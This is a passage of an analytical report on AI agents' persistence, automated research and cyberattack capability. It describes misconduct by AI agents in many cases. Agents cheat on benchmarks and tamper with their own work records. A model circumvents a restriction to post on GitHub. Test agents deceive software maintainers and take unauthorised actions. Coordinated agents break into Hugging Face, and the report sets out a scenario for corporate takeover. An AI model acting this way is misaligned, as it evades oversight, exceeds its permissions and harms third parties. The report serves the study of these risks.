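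Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they interpreted the failures. Some co-authors attribute the failures to faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion, rather than to a lack of creativity.

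### When the check is cheap but imperfect

In research between these extremes, a computer can score every attempt, but the score only approximates what the researchers want. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its research fellowship, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and giving in to a user who is wrong. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes, and checked the model's scores on several tests of the behaviour.

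The best methods reduced all ten problems and did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also warn that the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 methods.

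Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates success. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still appear about 2.6 standard deviations above average. Some agents exploited this by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating the researchers caught in 1,601 attempts. One of these resubmissions reached the top three. Chance can't fully explain the best methods' scores, though, because those methods also worked on the unseen test and on larger models.

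The agents improved without becoming more inventive. Their scores kept rising while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly, and 98% of their methods for reducing flattery of users relied on the same basic technique. Giving them a human researcher's idea to start from made no difference. When a second AI system rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the resulting methods did much better than the usual ones in a wider audit of one problem, but worse in an audit of another.

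So on these problems, persistent refinement of familiar ideas was enough to beat a single attempt by an expert. Chen and colleagues limit this conclusion to problems that researchers can already measure. Agents cannot improve their score on a problem if nobody has written a test for it, and progress would slow if the bad behaviour showed up only after days of work.

Even the available tests could mislead the agents, whose methods did not carry over to other tests when they optimised for one alone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility, that research which is hard to supervise could produce convincing results containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. More searching would not help in that case, because the search would already have stopped at a wrong answer.

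### What a check costs

A simple formula brings out the main difference between these cases. Let g be the cost of generating an idea, v the cost of checking it, and p the chance that it works. With a reliable check, the average cost of finding an idea that works is

(g + v)/p

Suppose generating an idea costs $1 and one idea in a thousand works. If checking each idea costs a cent, finding one that works costs $1,010 on average, and halving the cost of generating ideas nearly halves the total. If checking each idea costs $1,000, finding one that works costs about $1 million, and even generating ideas for free would lower this by only 0.1%. In both cases, doubling the share of ideas that work halves the total.

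Cheaper computation helps search replace judgement only when results are quick and easy to check. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an agent could test a method in about half an hour on one processor. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a trustworthy verdict took days of work by some of the few people who knew the subject well. When checks are that slow and so few people can do them, nobody can generate a thousand papers and keep the one that succeeds.

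The formula assumes that the check makes no mistakes. As an earlier example showed, when good ideas are rare, a check that accepts even 1% of bad ideas will accept more bad ideas than good ones. An easy but unreliable check may therefore leave someone with a laborious second round of checking.

The effort needed to check an answer probably doesn't explain all of the difference between these results. Open mathematical problems are stated precisely, while the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. To isolate the effect of checking, an experiment would have to give the same agents the same research question twice, once with a reliable automatic score and once without.

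### Better ideas or more attempts?

Perhaps persistence contributed little to the successes. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture worked for longer than earlier models, but it may also have produced better ideas.

The Erdős problems offer some evidence that ideas mattered a lot. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts and never needed more than $271. The other four models failed on both with a limit of $300. If they had been nearly as likely as Astra to succeed, eight failures out of eight would be very surprising. More money might have helped them, but Astra's advantage at this budget came from the model itself. That advantage could include skill at writing Lean as well as better mathematical ideas.

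Earlier results support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined 32 runs of GPT-5 on another set of mathematical problems and ruled out the possibility that it would solve many more of them if given 100 more attempts. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-5, so that limit was specific to GPT-5.

There is also some evidence that search can replace some inventive judgement. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes software that coordinates many agents and passes partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. Its developers ran it on the unit distance problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. They report that after 15 rounds it had independently arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. If so, organised search brought an ordinary public model close to the idea behind another model's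 well-known result. But this is the developers' own account of a draft, and they chose the problem already knowing that a solution existed.

OpenAI also measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of inference compute. This is the right kind of experiment, but it used a single problem that OpenAI already knew one of its models could solve.

To tell whether success comes from better ideas or more search, researchers would need to give a weaker and a stronger model the same unsolved problems, the same software and the same way of checking answers, then vary how much each model can search. If the weaker model matched the stronger one with a hundred times as much search, that much extra search would be making up for its weaker ideas. If its success rate levelled off below the stronger model's, some of the ideas needed would be out of its reach.

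A small version would give GPT-5.6 Sol a hundred attempts at each of the five problems that Astra solved. With a limit of $300 per attempt, it would cost at most $150,000, less than the researchers have already spent on Astra. If Sol failed every attempt at problem 74, its chance of success per attempt would probably be below 3%, while Astra has not yet failed. But using only problems that Astra had solved would favour Astra, so a full comparison would need to fix the list of problems before either model had tried them.

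The researchers could also divide the work between the two models, with the weaker one proposing ideas and the stronger one choosing which to pursue, and then swap the roles. If the weaker model did much better when the stronger one chose among its ideas, it would already have had good ideas but failed to recognise them.

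## How much harm can be done through computers with known methods?

A lack of new ideas limits what an AI agent can do to a computer network only if breaking in requires a new idea, and most recorded break-ins haven't required one. Attackers usually get in by using stolen passwords, deceiving employees, or exploiting outdated software, and success with these methods depends more on patience than on invention. Since early 2026, AI systems have also become good at finding previously unknown software flaws, so they may no longer lack the ideas needed to break into harder targets.

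### What human attackers rely on

In January 2016, Rob Joyce gave an unusually open talk about how governments break into computer networks. He led Tailored Access Operations, the US National Security Agency (NSA) unit that breaks into networks abroad. According to the technology news site Motherboard, Joyce rejected the idea that such units rely on zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. He said that "persistence and focus will get you in" without them.

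Much of that focus goes into learning about the target. The Register (2016) reports Joyce's claim that his unit often knew a network better than the people who had designed and ran it. A burglar who watches a house for a month may learn that the cleaner leaves a back window open on Thursdays, which the owner doesn't know. He can get in without inventing anything, but he has to recognise that the window matters.

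In *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier asked why the NSA had put Joyce on stage. An agency that collects unknown flaws might want others to worry about something else. Leaks that began later that year showed the NSA had tools built on such flaws.

One of those tools later helped other people cause serious damage. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft fixed in March 2017, a month before the tool leaked, but many organisations still hadn't installed the fix by June. That month, the creators of the malicious program NotPetya used the tool, along with stolen passwords, in an attack that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and estimates of the damage exceed $10 billion. Reusing the tool required much less inventive judgement than somebody at the NSA had needed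 to build it.

Some attacks have needed more than known methods. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, used four previously unknown software flaws. By contrast, the attackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 relied on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and months of studying the power companies' networks. Engineers restored the power within hours.

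### How breaches begin

The Google-owned security firm Mandiant investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers its investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. SecurityWeek lists the most common ways in:

| First way in | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% |
| Deceiving someone by voice | 11% |
| Using access left by an earlier intrusion | 10% |
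| Using stolen login details | 9% |
| Deceiving someone by email | 6% |

The first row combines flaws that already had a fix with flaws nobody knew about, so attackers first got in through unknown flaws in at most about a third of these cases, not counting any used in the earlier intrusions. In its summary of the full report, Google attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins to human and systemic failures. Google did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, although attackers were using it more, especially early in their attacks.

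These figures probably undercount both the simplest and the most skilful attacks. A small shop that loses money to a fraudster is unlikely to hire Mandiant, and the most skilful intruders may never be noticed. The shares also cover only cases in which investigators could identify the way in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. An unknown flaw is harder to identify than a stolen password, so the share in the first row may be too low.

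Mandiant's figures also suggest how long intruders can work before anyone notices. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers. If the risk of discovery were the same every day, these medians would imply a daily risk of about 5% in the typical case and 0.6% for those two groups.

An agent that did two weeks' work in an afternoon would avoid most of this risk if the chance of being caught depended on how long an intruder stayed. Working faster wouldn't help if it depended on what the intruder did, because the agent would still do the same things. The medians don't show which is closer to the truth, and they leave out intruders who haven't been found.

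Criminals can also buy an ability they lack. Some groups specialise in breaking into computer systems and pass the access to others. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's researchers see this as a sign of closer cooperation and think many handovers are automatic. Someone who has a persistent agent but can't get into a company's systems could therefore buy access from another group.

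### Where AI could make attacks cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to identify the stages of an attack where AI would help most. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with a large set of incident records, and compiled typical attack chains. They asked experts to estimate the resources each stage had required of attackers in past cases, relative to the other stages. They then looked for bottlenecks, which are stages that significantly hinder attackers and so give defenders a better chance to interfere.

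A short calculation shows why the relative costs matter. If a stage accounts for a share s of an attack's cost, and AI makes that stage k times cheaper, the whole attack costs

1 − s + s/k

times as much as before. Making a stage that accounts for 60% of the cost ten times cheaper cuts the total by 54%. Making a stage that accounts for 5% completely free cuts it by only 5%. After the first improvement, the once-dominant stage accounts for just 13% of what remains, so any further large saving has to come from other stages.

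The stage that takes the most resources differs between attacks. For a target like Stuxnet's, it may be finding unknown flaws, while for telephone fraud it may be learning enough about an employee to sound convincing. We can't tell from the 12,000 attempts where AI most reduces the resources needed, because they show where attackers have tried AI and not how much it helped them.

Rodriguez and colleagues also argued that existing tests of AI systems paid too little attention to how attackers avoid detection and keep their access, where AI could be particularly useful. Stealth was one of the weaknesses METR found in agents in early 2026. If it remains one, staying hidden will account for a larger share of the difficulty as the other stages of an attack become easier.

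### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to break into organisations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and judges it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Even a handful might satisfy a spy agency interested in any of the 30. AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, mostly with freely available security-testing software.

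People still made the decisions on which the rest depended. They chose the targets, approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. So the 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the activity AI carried out, not how much of the judgement it supplied. But that judgement took little human time. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

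Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the group using it had to check everything. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The group could test a password quickly, although each failed login might alert the target. Recognising that a supposed secret was already public required someone who knew what was worth stealing.

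IAPS's memo *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes the campaign as apparently the first publicly known case of AI carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets by itself, but says the operation's actual impact is unknown. Nearly everything public about the case comes from Anthropic, which could see how the group used Claude but saw less of what happened inside the victims' networks. Misuse has since become more common, or at least easier to count. The malware catalogue Malpedia links Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report to 37 separately labelled groups, though some may not have broken into anything.

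### AI systems that find unknown flaws

The model GTG-1002 used mostly applied existing tools. Within seven months, Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how the company withheld this model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of that ability and gave defenders early access.

One of the flaws Anthropic announced had been in FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, for 16 years. According to the company, automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing it. A language model found the flaw because it can read the code and work out where the programmers might have gone wrong, whereas those tools try huge numbers of inputs with little information about what the program is for.

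Many unknown flaws are familiar kinds of mistake in places where nobody has looked carefully, so finding one doesn't always take a new idea. An agent can often check a suspected flaw by testing it on its own copy of the program. The work therefore suits a patient system with reasonable judgement, much as the Erdős problems suited a system that could check its proofs. Describing a new kind of flaw would be stronger evidence of invention.

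Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra is far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning flaws into working attacks. Socket sells software security, so it has an interest in the subject, but it draws on OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI placed Astra at the top level of its cyber risk scale. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems and building working attacks on them without help. Being unable to invent new attacks may no longer keep AI systems out of such targets.

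### Attacks that nobody asked for

Some AI agents have attacked targets outside their assignment during security tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, and some agents acted on the real internet. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), on Schneier's blog, attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. In the most serious run, the agent created false identities and tried to deceive people who maintain freely available software. One agent signed off in Danish when writing to a maintainer who spoke it.

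These were familiar forms of deception, adapted to particular people. Mythos 5 did not solve its assigned challenge in any of the runs where it took unsanctioned actions. Alert people and the defences of online platforms stopped some of its efforts, and it also ran out of tokens. An attacker with more money could buy more tokens, but could not remove the other two obstacles that way.

AISI later tested a pre-release version of Astra in a complete simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, so one success can expose many victims.

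These rates depend on both propensity and capacity, because an agent has to attempt the attack and then succeed at it. Suppose Sol attempted it in 63% of runs and succeeded in 10% of those attempts, while Astra attempted it in 40% of runs and succeeded in 73% of those. The results would almost exactly match AISI's, even though Astra would be less inclined to attack. The same results could also occur if the two were equally skilled and Astra were more inclined to attack.

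OpenAI's system card for Astra describes it as better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Astra might well behave better in ordinary work and still complete more attacks in AISI's simulation. However, Socket notes that in independent tests Astra sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without receiving it, which is hard to explain by skill alone.

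Nobody had asked for these attacks. A user who requested one would probably get it more often, so 29.2% is more likely to understate than overstate what the model could do in that simulation. Real targets may be harder to attack, because real people can become suspicious in ways that a simulation doesn't capture.

### Agents that support themselves

An agent that depends on its user's account stops when the user or the provider closes it. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in a 2026 report about agents that would have no such dependence. The Romanian news site Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie* explains his distinction between "persistent" agents, which escape human control while pursuing a limited task, and "sovereign" agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. (His use of "persistent"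 is narrower than the meaning here.)

Hayum describes three ways an agent could become sovereign. Someone could tell it to survive, give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or give it a task that it concludes is best done by staying in operation. The agent would then obtain computing power, copy itself across networks and resist attempts to shut it down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had already discussed AI systems that pay for and extend their own operation.

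Such an agent might not need to be good at making money. If it costs $50 a day to run, a single gain of $1,000 would keep it running for 20 days. It could get that money through known methods of fraud or through honest work. Finding somewhere to run might be harder, because the strongest models normally run on computers that their developers or large cloud companies control. An agent would need a stolen copy of such a model, a weaker model that anybody can download, or an account that its provider failed to close.

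Whether a population of these agents grew would depend on how quickly people removed them. If each copy sets up an average of one new copy a month and survives for three weeks, it leaves about 0.7 successors and the population shrinks. If it survives for six weeks, it leaves about 1.4 and the population grows. Slow, unremarkable agents could therefore survive where faster, cleverer ones that attracted attention died out.

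Nobody has publicly demonstrated a population like this. Hayum cites Conway, a platform launched in February 2026 whose developers claimed to have built AI that could support itself, reproduce and evolve, but acknowledges that agents' abilities were still limited then. *On the Loose*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that the agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face neither copied themselves nor sought their own computing power. It still predicts that self-sustaining agents will arrive, because an agent with a distant goal has a reason to protect its money, access and copies.

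Governments may develop some of these abilities deliberately. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes documents in which the US Army seeks agents that can find targets, copy themselves to nearby devices and erase themselves afterwards, with minimal human oversight. It isn't clear whether a working version exists. Experts warned that the agents could pass through a water utility or a small business on the way to a military target. An earlier attack, NotPetya, spread far beyond its intended victims.

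### Many break-ins or one catastrophe?

Small intrusions may soon need very little skill or even intent. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and it carried out what Axios calls the country's first known autonomous AI hack. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

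Many ordinary break-ins don't necessarily add up to something like Amodei's scenario. Anterola and colleagues assumed that a successful theft of login details causes $10,000 in damage, so it would take a million thefts to match one $10 billion attack. If those thefts were spread over a year and across many countries, they would be expensive, but banks would refund customers, companies would reset passwords, and society would keep functioning.

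Ordinary break-ins would be more dangerous if they happened at the same time. NotPetya caused so much damage because thousands of connected machines shared the same weakness, so it could spread from one to another. Simultaneous attacks could also exhaust the people who repair the damage. Mandiant's investigators spent more than 500,000 hours on cases in 2025, which is about 250 people working full time for a year, and nobody can train thousands more investigators in a week. An agent that can run thousands of ordinary break-ins at once can therefore do more harm than one that has to run them in turn, even if it knows no new methods.

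Defenders can also use agents that never tire, but they have more to protect. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) examines the burden on defenders of covering every weakness when an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that would let an intruder in, defenders find and fix 95 of them, and attackers find 20. If the two sides' discoveries are independent, there is a 68% chance that attackers have found at least one unfixed flaw. Fixing 99 would reduce that chance to 20%.

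If attackers and defenders used similar models, their discoveries would probably overlap. Repeated runs of a model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so a defender who searches first may find most of what an attacker with the same model would find later. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access. Early access helps less against an attacker who has a better model or can search for much longer.

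Fixing a software flaw protects only those who install the fix. A software company can write one fix for millions of customers, but a hospital may have to test it first and wait until it can safely switch off the affected machines. During that time, attackers can study the published fix to learn what the flaw was. AI can help them do this faster, but it can't make it safe for the hospital to switch off a machine that a patient depends on.

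## What did a highly persistent model do in the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test set by OpenAI. Most of them ran a model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, so the attack is the closest thing so far to a test of what extra persistence adds. But it was not controlled, and a smaller example from inside OpenAI is easier to interpret.

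### An hour spent on one restriction

One public benchmark challenges people and AI systems to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The long-running OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture found a better training schedule. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's rules ask for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A restriction blocked the model's access to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, according to OpenAI, but the new model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restriction, found one, and submitted its results.

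OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six record-setting entries in a row credited the idea, so the model's disobedience probably did more good than harm. The incident still shows that a user can't always undo what a persistent agent has done.

The earlier models may have quit too soon. Suppose a model has a one in sixty chance of finding the weakness in each minute of trying. It will succeed 8% of the time if it quits after five minutes, but 87% of the time if it keeps going for two hours. An evaluator who watched it quit would probably conclude that the restriction was secure. The new model may instead have been better at finding weaknesses, and we can't tell which from a single example. OpenAI doesn't say whether this was the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

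### From a blocked task to a break-in

The attack began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that OpenAI was using to measure its models' hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to get the flag. They included these tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable.

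Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each supposedly isolated from the others. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board, which is no more than about 6% of all the agents if OpenAI launched at least 20,000.

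Impossible tasks seem to have driven agents to the board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. (The 198 tasks are only 22% of the total, fewer than the creators' estimate of impossible ones. Some models may have retrieved flags by routes the creators didn't intend, which OpenAI's scoring would have accepted.)

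The agents became interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier attempts at such tests, which might show how the scoring worked. On July 10, one agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Early the next morning, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on one of the servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's network.

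METR identified 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, and more than 90% of them took part. Around 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13. The attack had therefore lost most of its strength before Hugging Face ended it, so we can't treat the damage it did as the most these agents could have done.

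### Repetition, division of labour and new ideas

The attack combined work of very different kinds. The table gives a rough sorting of the main milestones by what each seems to have needed most:

| Milestone | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Finding login details that people had exposed online | Repetition |
| Repeating a successful attack on more of Hugging Face's servers | Repetition |
| Learning how the scorer started after an agent had finished | Division of labour |
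| Spreading through Hugging Face's network within hours | Division of labour |
| Finding a way to make the servers disclose internal files | A new idea |
| Finding previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used | A new idea |

Persistence alone would have produced only what the first two rows describe. The last two needed inventive judgement, though perhaps not much, since the previously unknown flaws included familiar kinds of programming mistake. OpenAI describes part of the attack as a creative combination of publicly available tools, which resembles the unit distance result.

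Learning how the scorer worked is the clearest example of something one agent couldn't do alone, however long it worked. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it never saw what happened next. Several agents ended their own runs so that the others could find out, often after a "recruiter" had urged them to do it for everyone's benefit. Most of these experiments failed, but one revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

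Much of this work went through a single coordinator. It had the same impossible task as the agent that started the board but a much larger token budget, so that agent passed its notes to the coordinator. The coordinator then divided the work among hundreds of agents. It sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face itself.

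A simple calculation shows why a shared board can matter so much. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone will make all three about once in a million tries, so even among 700 isolated agents, the chance that any of them completes the attack is

1 − (1 − 0.01³)^700 ≈ 0.07%

If the agents share every discovery, it is enough for somebody to make each one. The chance of completing the attack becomes

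(1 − 0.99^700)³ ≈ 99.7%

The agents in the second case are no more skilled or persistent than those in the first. Sharing gives them the same advantage an agent gets when it retries only the failed step in a chain.

The real benefit was smaller than this, because the agents were copies of the same two models and their ideas weren't independent. For example, two of them separately thought of personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. The agents also weren't equally productive, since one agent found both the login details and the way to make the servers disclose files. The board made each discovery available to everyone, so the attack depended heavily on its best agents, as in Hirshleifer's best-shot case.

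METR judges that the agents together achieved several things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. But it ran no experiment to confirm this, and it acknowledges that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Other agents confidently predicted when their machines would next restart, but were wrong.

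Shared notes can also outlast the agents that wrote them. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. These later agents benefited from the earlier agents' persistence without having been persistent themselves.

### Days of work on a check that did not exist

Within an hour of the board's first message, one agent suggested how the benchmark generated its flags, the answers to its tasks. Another agent later confirmed that the method worked. Any agent could then have produced the flag for its own task and submitted it.

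The agents didn't think this would be enough. Their instructions said that an agent would fail if it used anything other than the intended flaw, and they concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would check this by reading the record of their work. Agents warned newcomers not to look at their own flags, in case the scorer noticed. But OpenAI wasn't running this check. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days on elaborate plans to defeat the check, and by July 13 they had found no general way to do it. Many also tried to tamper with the records of their own work.

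The agents' false belief was reasonable given what they had read, and they had no easy way to test it because they never saw their scores. Their decision to break into Hugging Face was harder to defend, because METR found that they often had no clear idea how it would help them and only hoped to find something interesting. The coordinator hoped that the programs it had to attack might be running on the same network. METR found no good reason for this hope, and the agents sent to look found no sign of the programs there.

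The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer showed better judgment than some others. It later considered a riskier version for itself, but dropped the plan because it estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and have perhaps more than a 20% risk of failure.

As in earlier cases, the effect of persistence seemed to depend on whether the models could check their progress. They could quickly tell whether each step of the break-in had worked, because a server either returned a file or didn't. They had no such way to check whether the break-in would improve their scores, and more effort only took them further in the wrong direction.

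The attack was useless to the agents because their goal was mistaken, but it still harmed Hugging Face. The agents ran commands on 41 of its servers, took internal login details, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also used accounts belonging to other organisations' customers during the attack.

A person could also have easily corrected the agents' poor choice of goal. Someone who wanted Hugging Face's private data could have said so in a sentence, and the break-in would then have served the agents' goal. An ordinary user would have found it much harder to make up for a lack of skill at breaking in. The agents' poor choice of goal is therefore less reassuring than it looks for estimating harmful-action capacity.

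### How much was due to persistence?

OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates that the internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and Sol for about 5%. For several reasons, this may be weaker evidence than it seems that a persistent model behaves very differently from an ordinary one of similar size.

The most basic problem is that neither report gives the number of agents that ran each model. If 95% of the agents launched ran the internal model, its share of the attack is what we would expect if the two models behaved the same way. If only half ran it, its agents were 19 times as likely to join the attack as the other model's agents.

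Comparing only agents that had already reached the board partly avoids this problem. OpenAI searched for such agents and found 1,074 running the internal model and 122 running Sol. Sol therefore made up about 10% of the agents there but only about 5% of the attackers. With 700 attackers, about 62% of the internal model's agents on the board attacked, compared with 29% of Sol's. These figures are rough because the 5% is rounded and represents only 35 agents. Sol's agents may also have had smaller token budgets, so that more of them had finished before the attack began.

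Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that persistence was the cause. OpenAI trained the internal model for both persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other abilities, and either could explain why it joined a group project so readily. Models "comparable in scale" may also differ in hacking skill. To separate the effects of persistence and collaboration, researchers would need models trained for one and not the other, with the same tasks and budgets, some with access to a message board and some without. Nobody can run this experiment on the model from the attack for now, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it. METR's investigators couldn't question it either.

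The best evidence about persistence itself comes from OpenAI varying how many reasoning tokens agents could use. The share of agents that joined the message board rose with the amount of reasoning. This fits the idea that an agent with more time will eventually try things it wasn't supposed to. But joining the board doesn't show that an agent attacked successfully, and agents that ran for longer also had more time to find a board that others had built.

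Sol's part in the attack suggests that persistence matters less once somebody has shared a method. One Sol agent reproduced the technique for running commands, without having to discover it, and used it on a different Hugging Face server. A less persistent model can therefore become more dangerous when it works alongside a more persistent one, and testing the less persistent one alone would miss this.

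OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure what the models could do. This makes the case more informative about the models' capacity but less informative about how they would behave in OpenAI's products. In later experiments that it describes as preliminary, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for customers.

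The investigation was also limited. It covered only the dates OpenAI chose and seven questions the two sides agreed on, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. METR says the removals weren't important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It estimates that its records covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, but they included almost no agents that never found the board. We therefore know much more about why agents joined the attack than about why most didn't. The investigators also relied on AI analysts that made mistakes.

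### Accident, warning or half of a takeover?

OpenAI concludes that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. On this account, a long-running agent is both useful and dangerous because it keeps trying when the approved methods fail. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence, and messages from other agents.

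The combination may not be so rare. OpenAI's history of the incident begins in May, when an agent in training couldn't reach some files it needed and tried to get around the restriction. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes. OpenAI also admits that it has too many training tasks to make sure they can all be solved in the intended way. Some tasks had rewarded cheating. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it gained access to the original and copied it, and training reinforced this. Training had therefore already encouraged some of the misbehaviour that persistence may have amplified in July.

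Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, drew a far more alarming conclusion in a personal essay published that week. Six months before the attack, researchers had documented cheating by single agents, such as editing a test so that it would pass. Cotra wrote that the attack felt like "more than 50%" of the way from that cheating to a full AI takeover.

Many readers took this to mean that a takeover was only months away. Cotra later explained that she was thinking of the scale of the agents' cooperation, how ambitious and long-lasting their goals were, and how willing they were to deceive. Another advance of the same size could lead agents to try to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be capable of within about six months. From there, she argues, they could weaken the company's security, draw in newer and more capable models, and gradually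 gain control of the company's work. If governments and armies had come to depend on the company's systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power.

Her estimate therefore describes how far agents' behaviour has changed, not how close they are to being able to overpower anyone. One reader replied with a list of possible means of takeover, including robots, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, and observed that most of them would not be available within six months. On Cotra's route, agents wouldn't need such means until they controlled a company that others relied on. But each stage depends on the one before it, and the 50% is an impression of how far agents have come along a route that none have completed.

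A sceptic could accept everything in METR's report and still see the attack mainly as a failure of containment. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with huge budgets and let them share a service that didn't isolate them from one another. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an earlier run of the same benchmark, and staff who knew agents were using an improvised message board decided not to stop the run. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Another reader of Cotra's essay offered a simpler explanation than rogue agents: the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do that.

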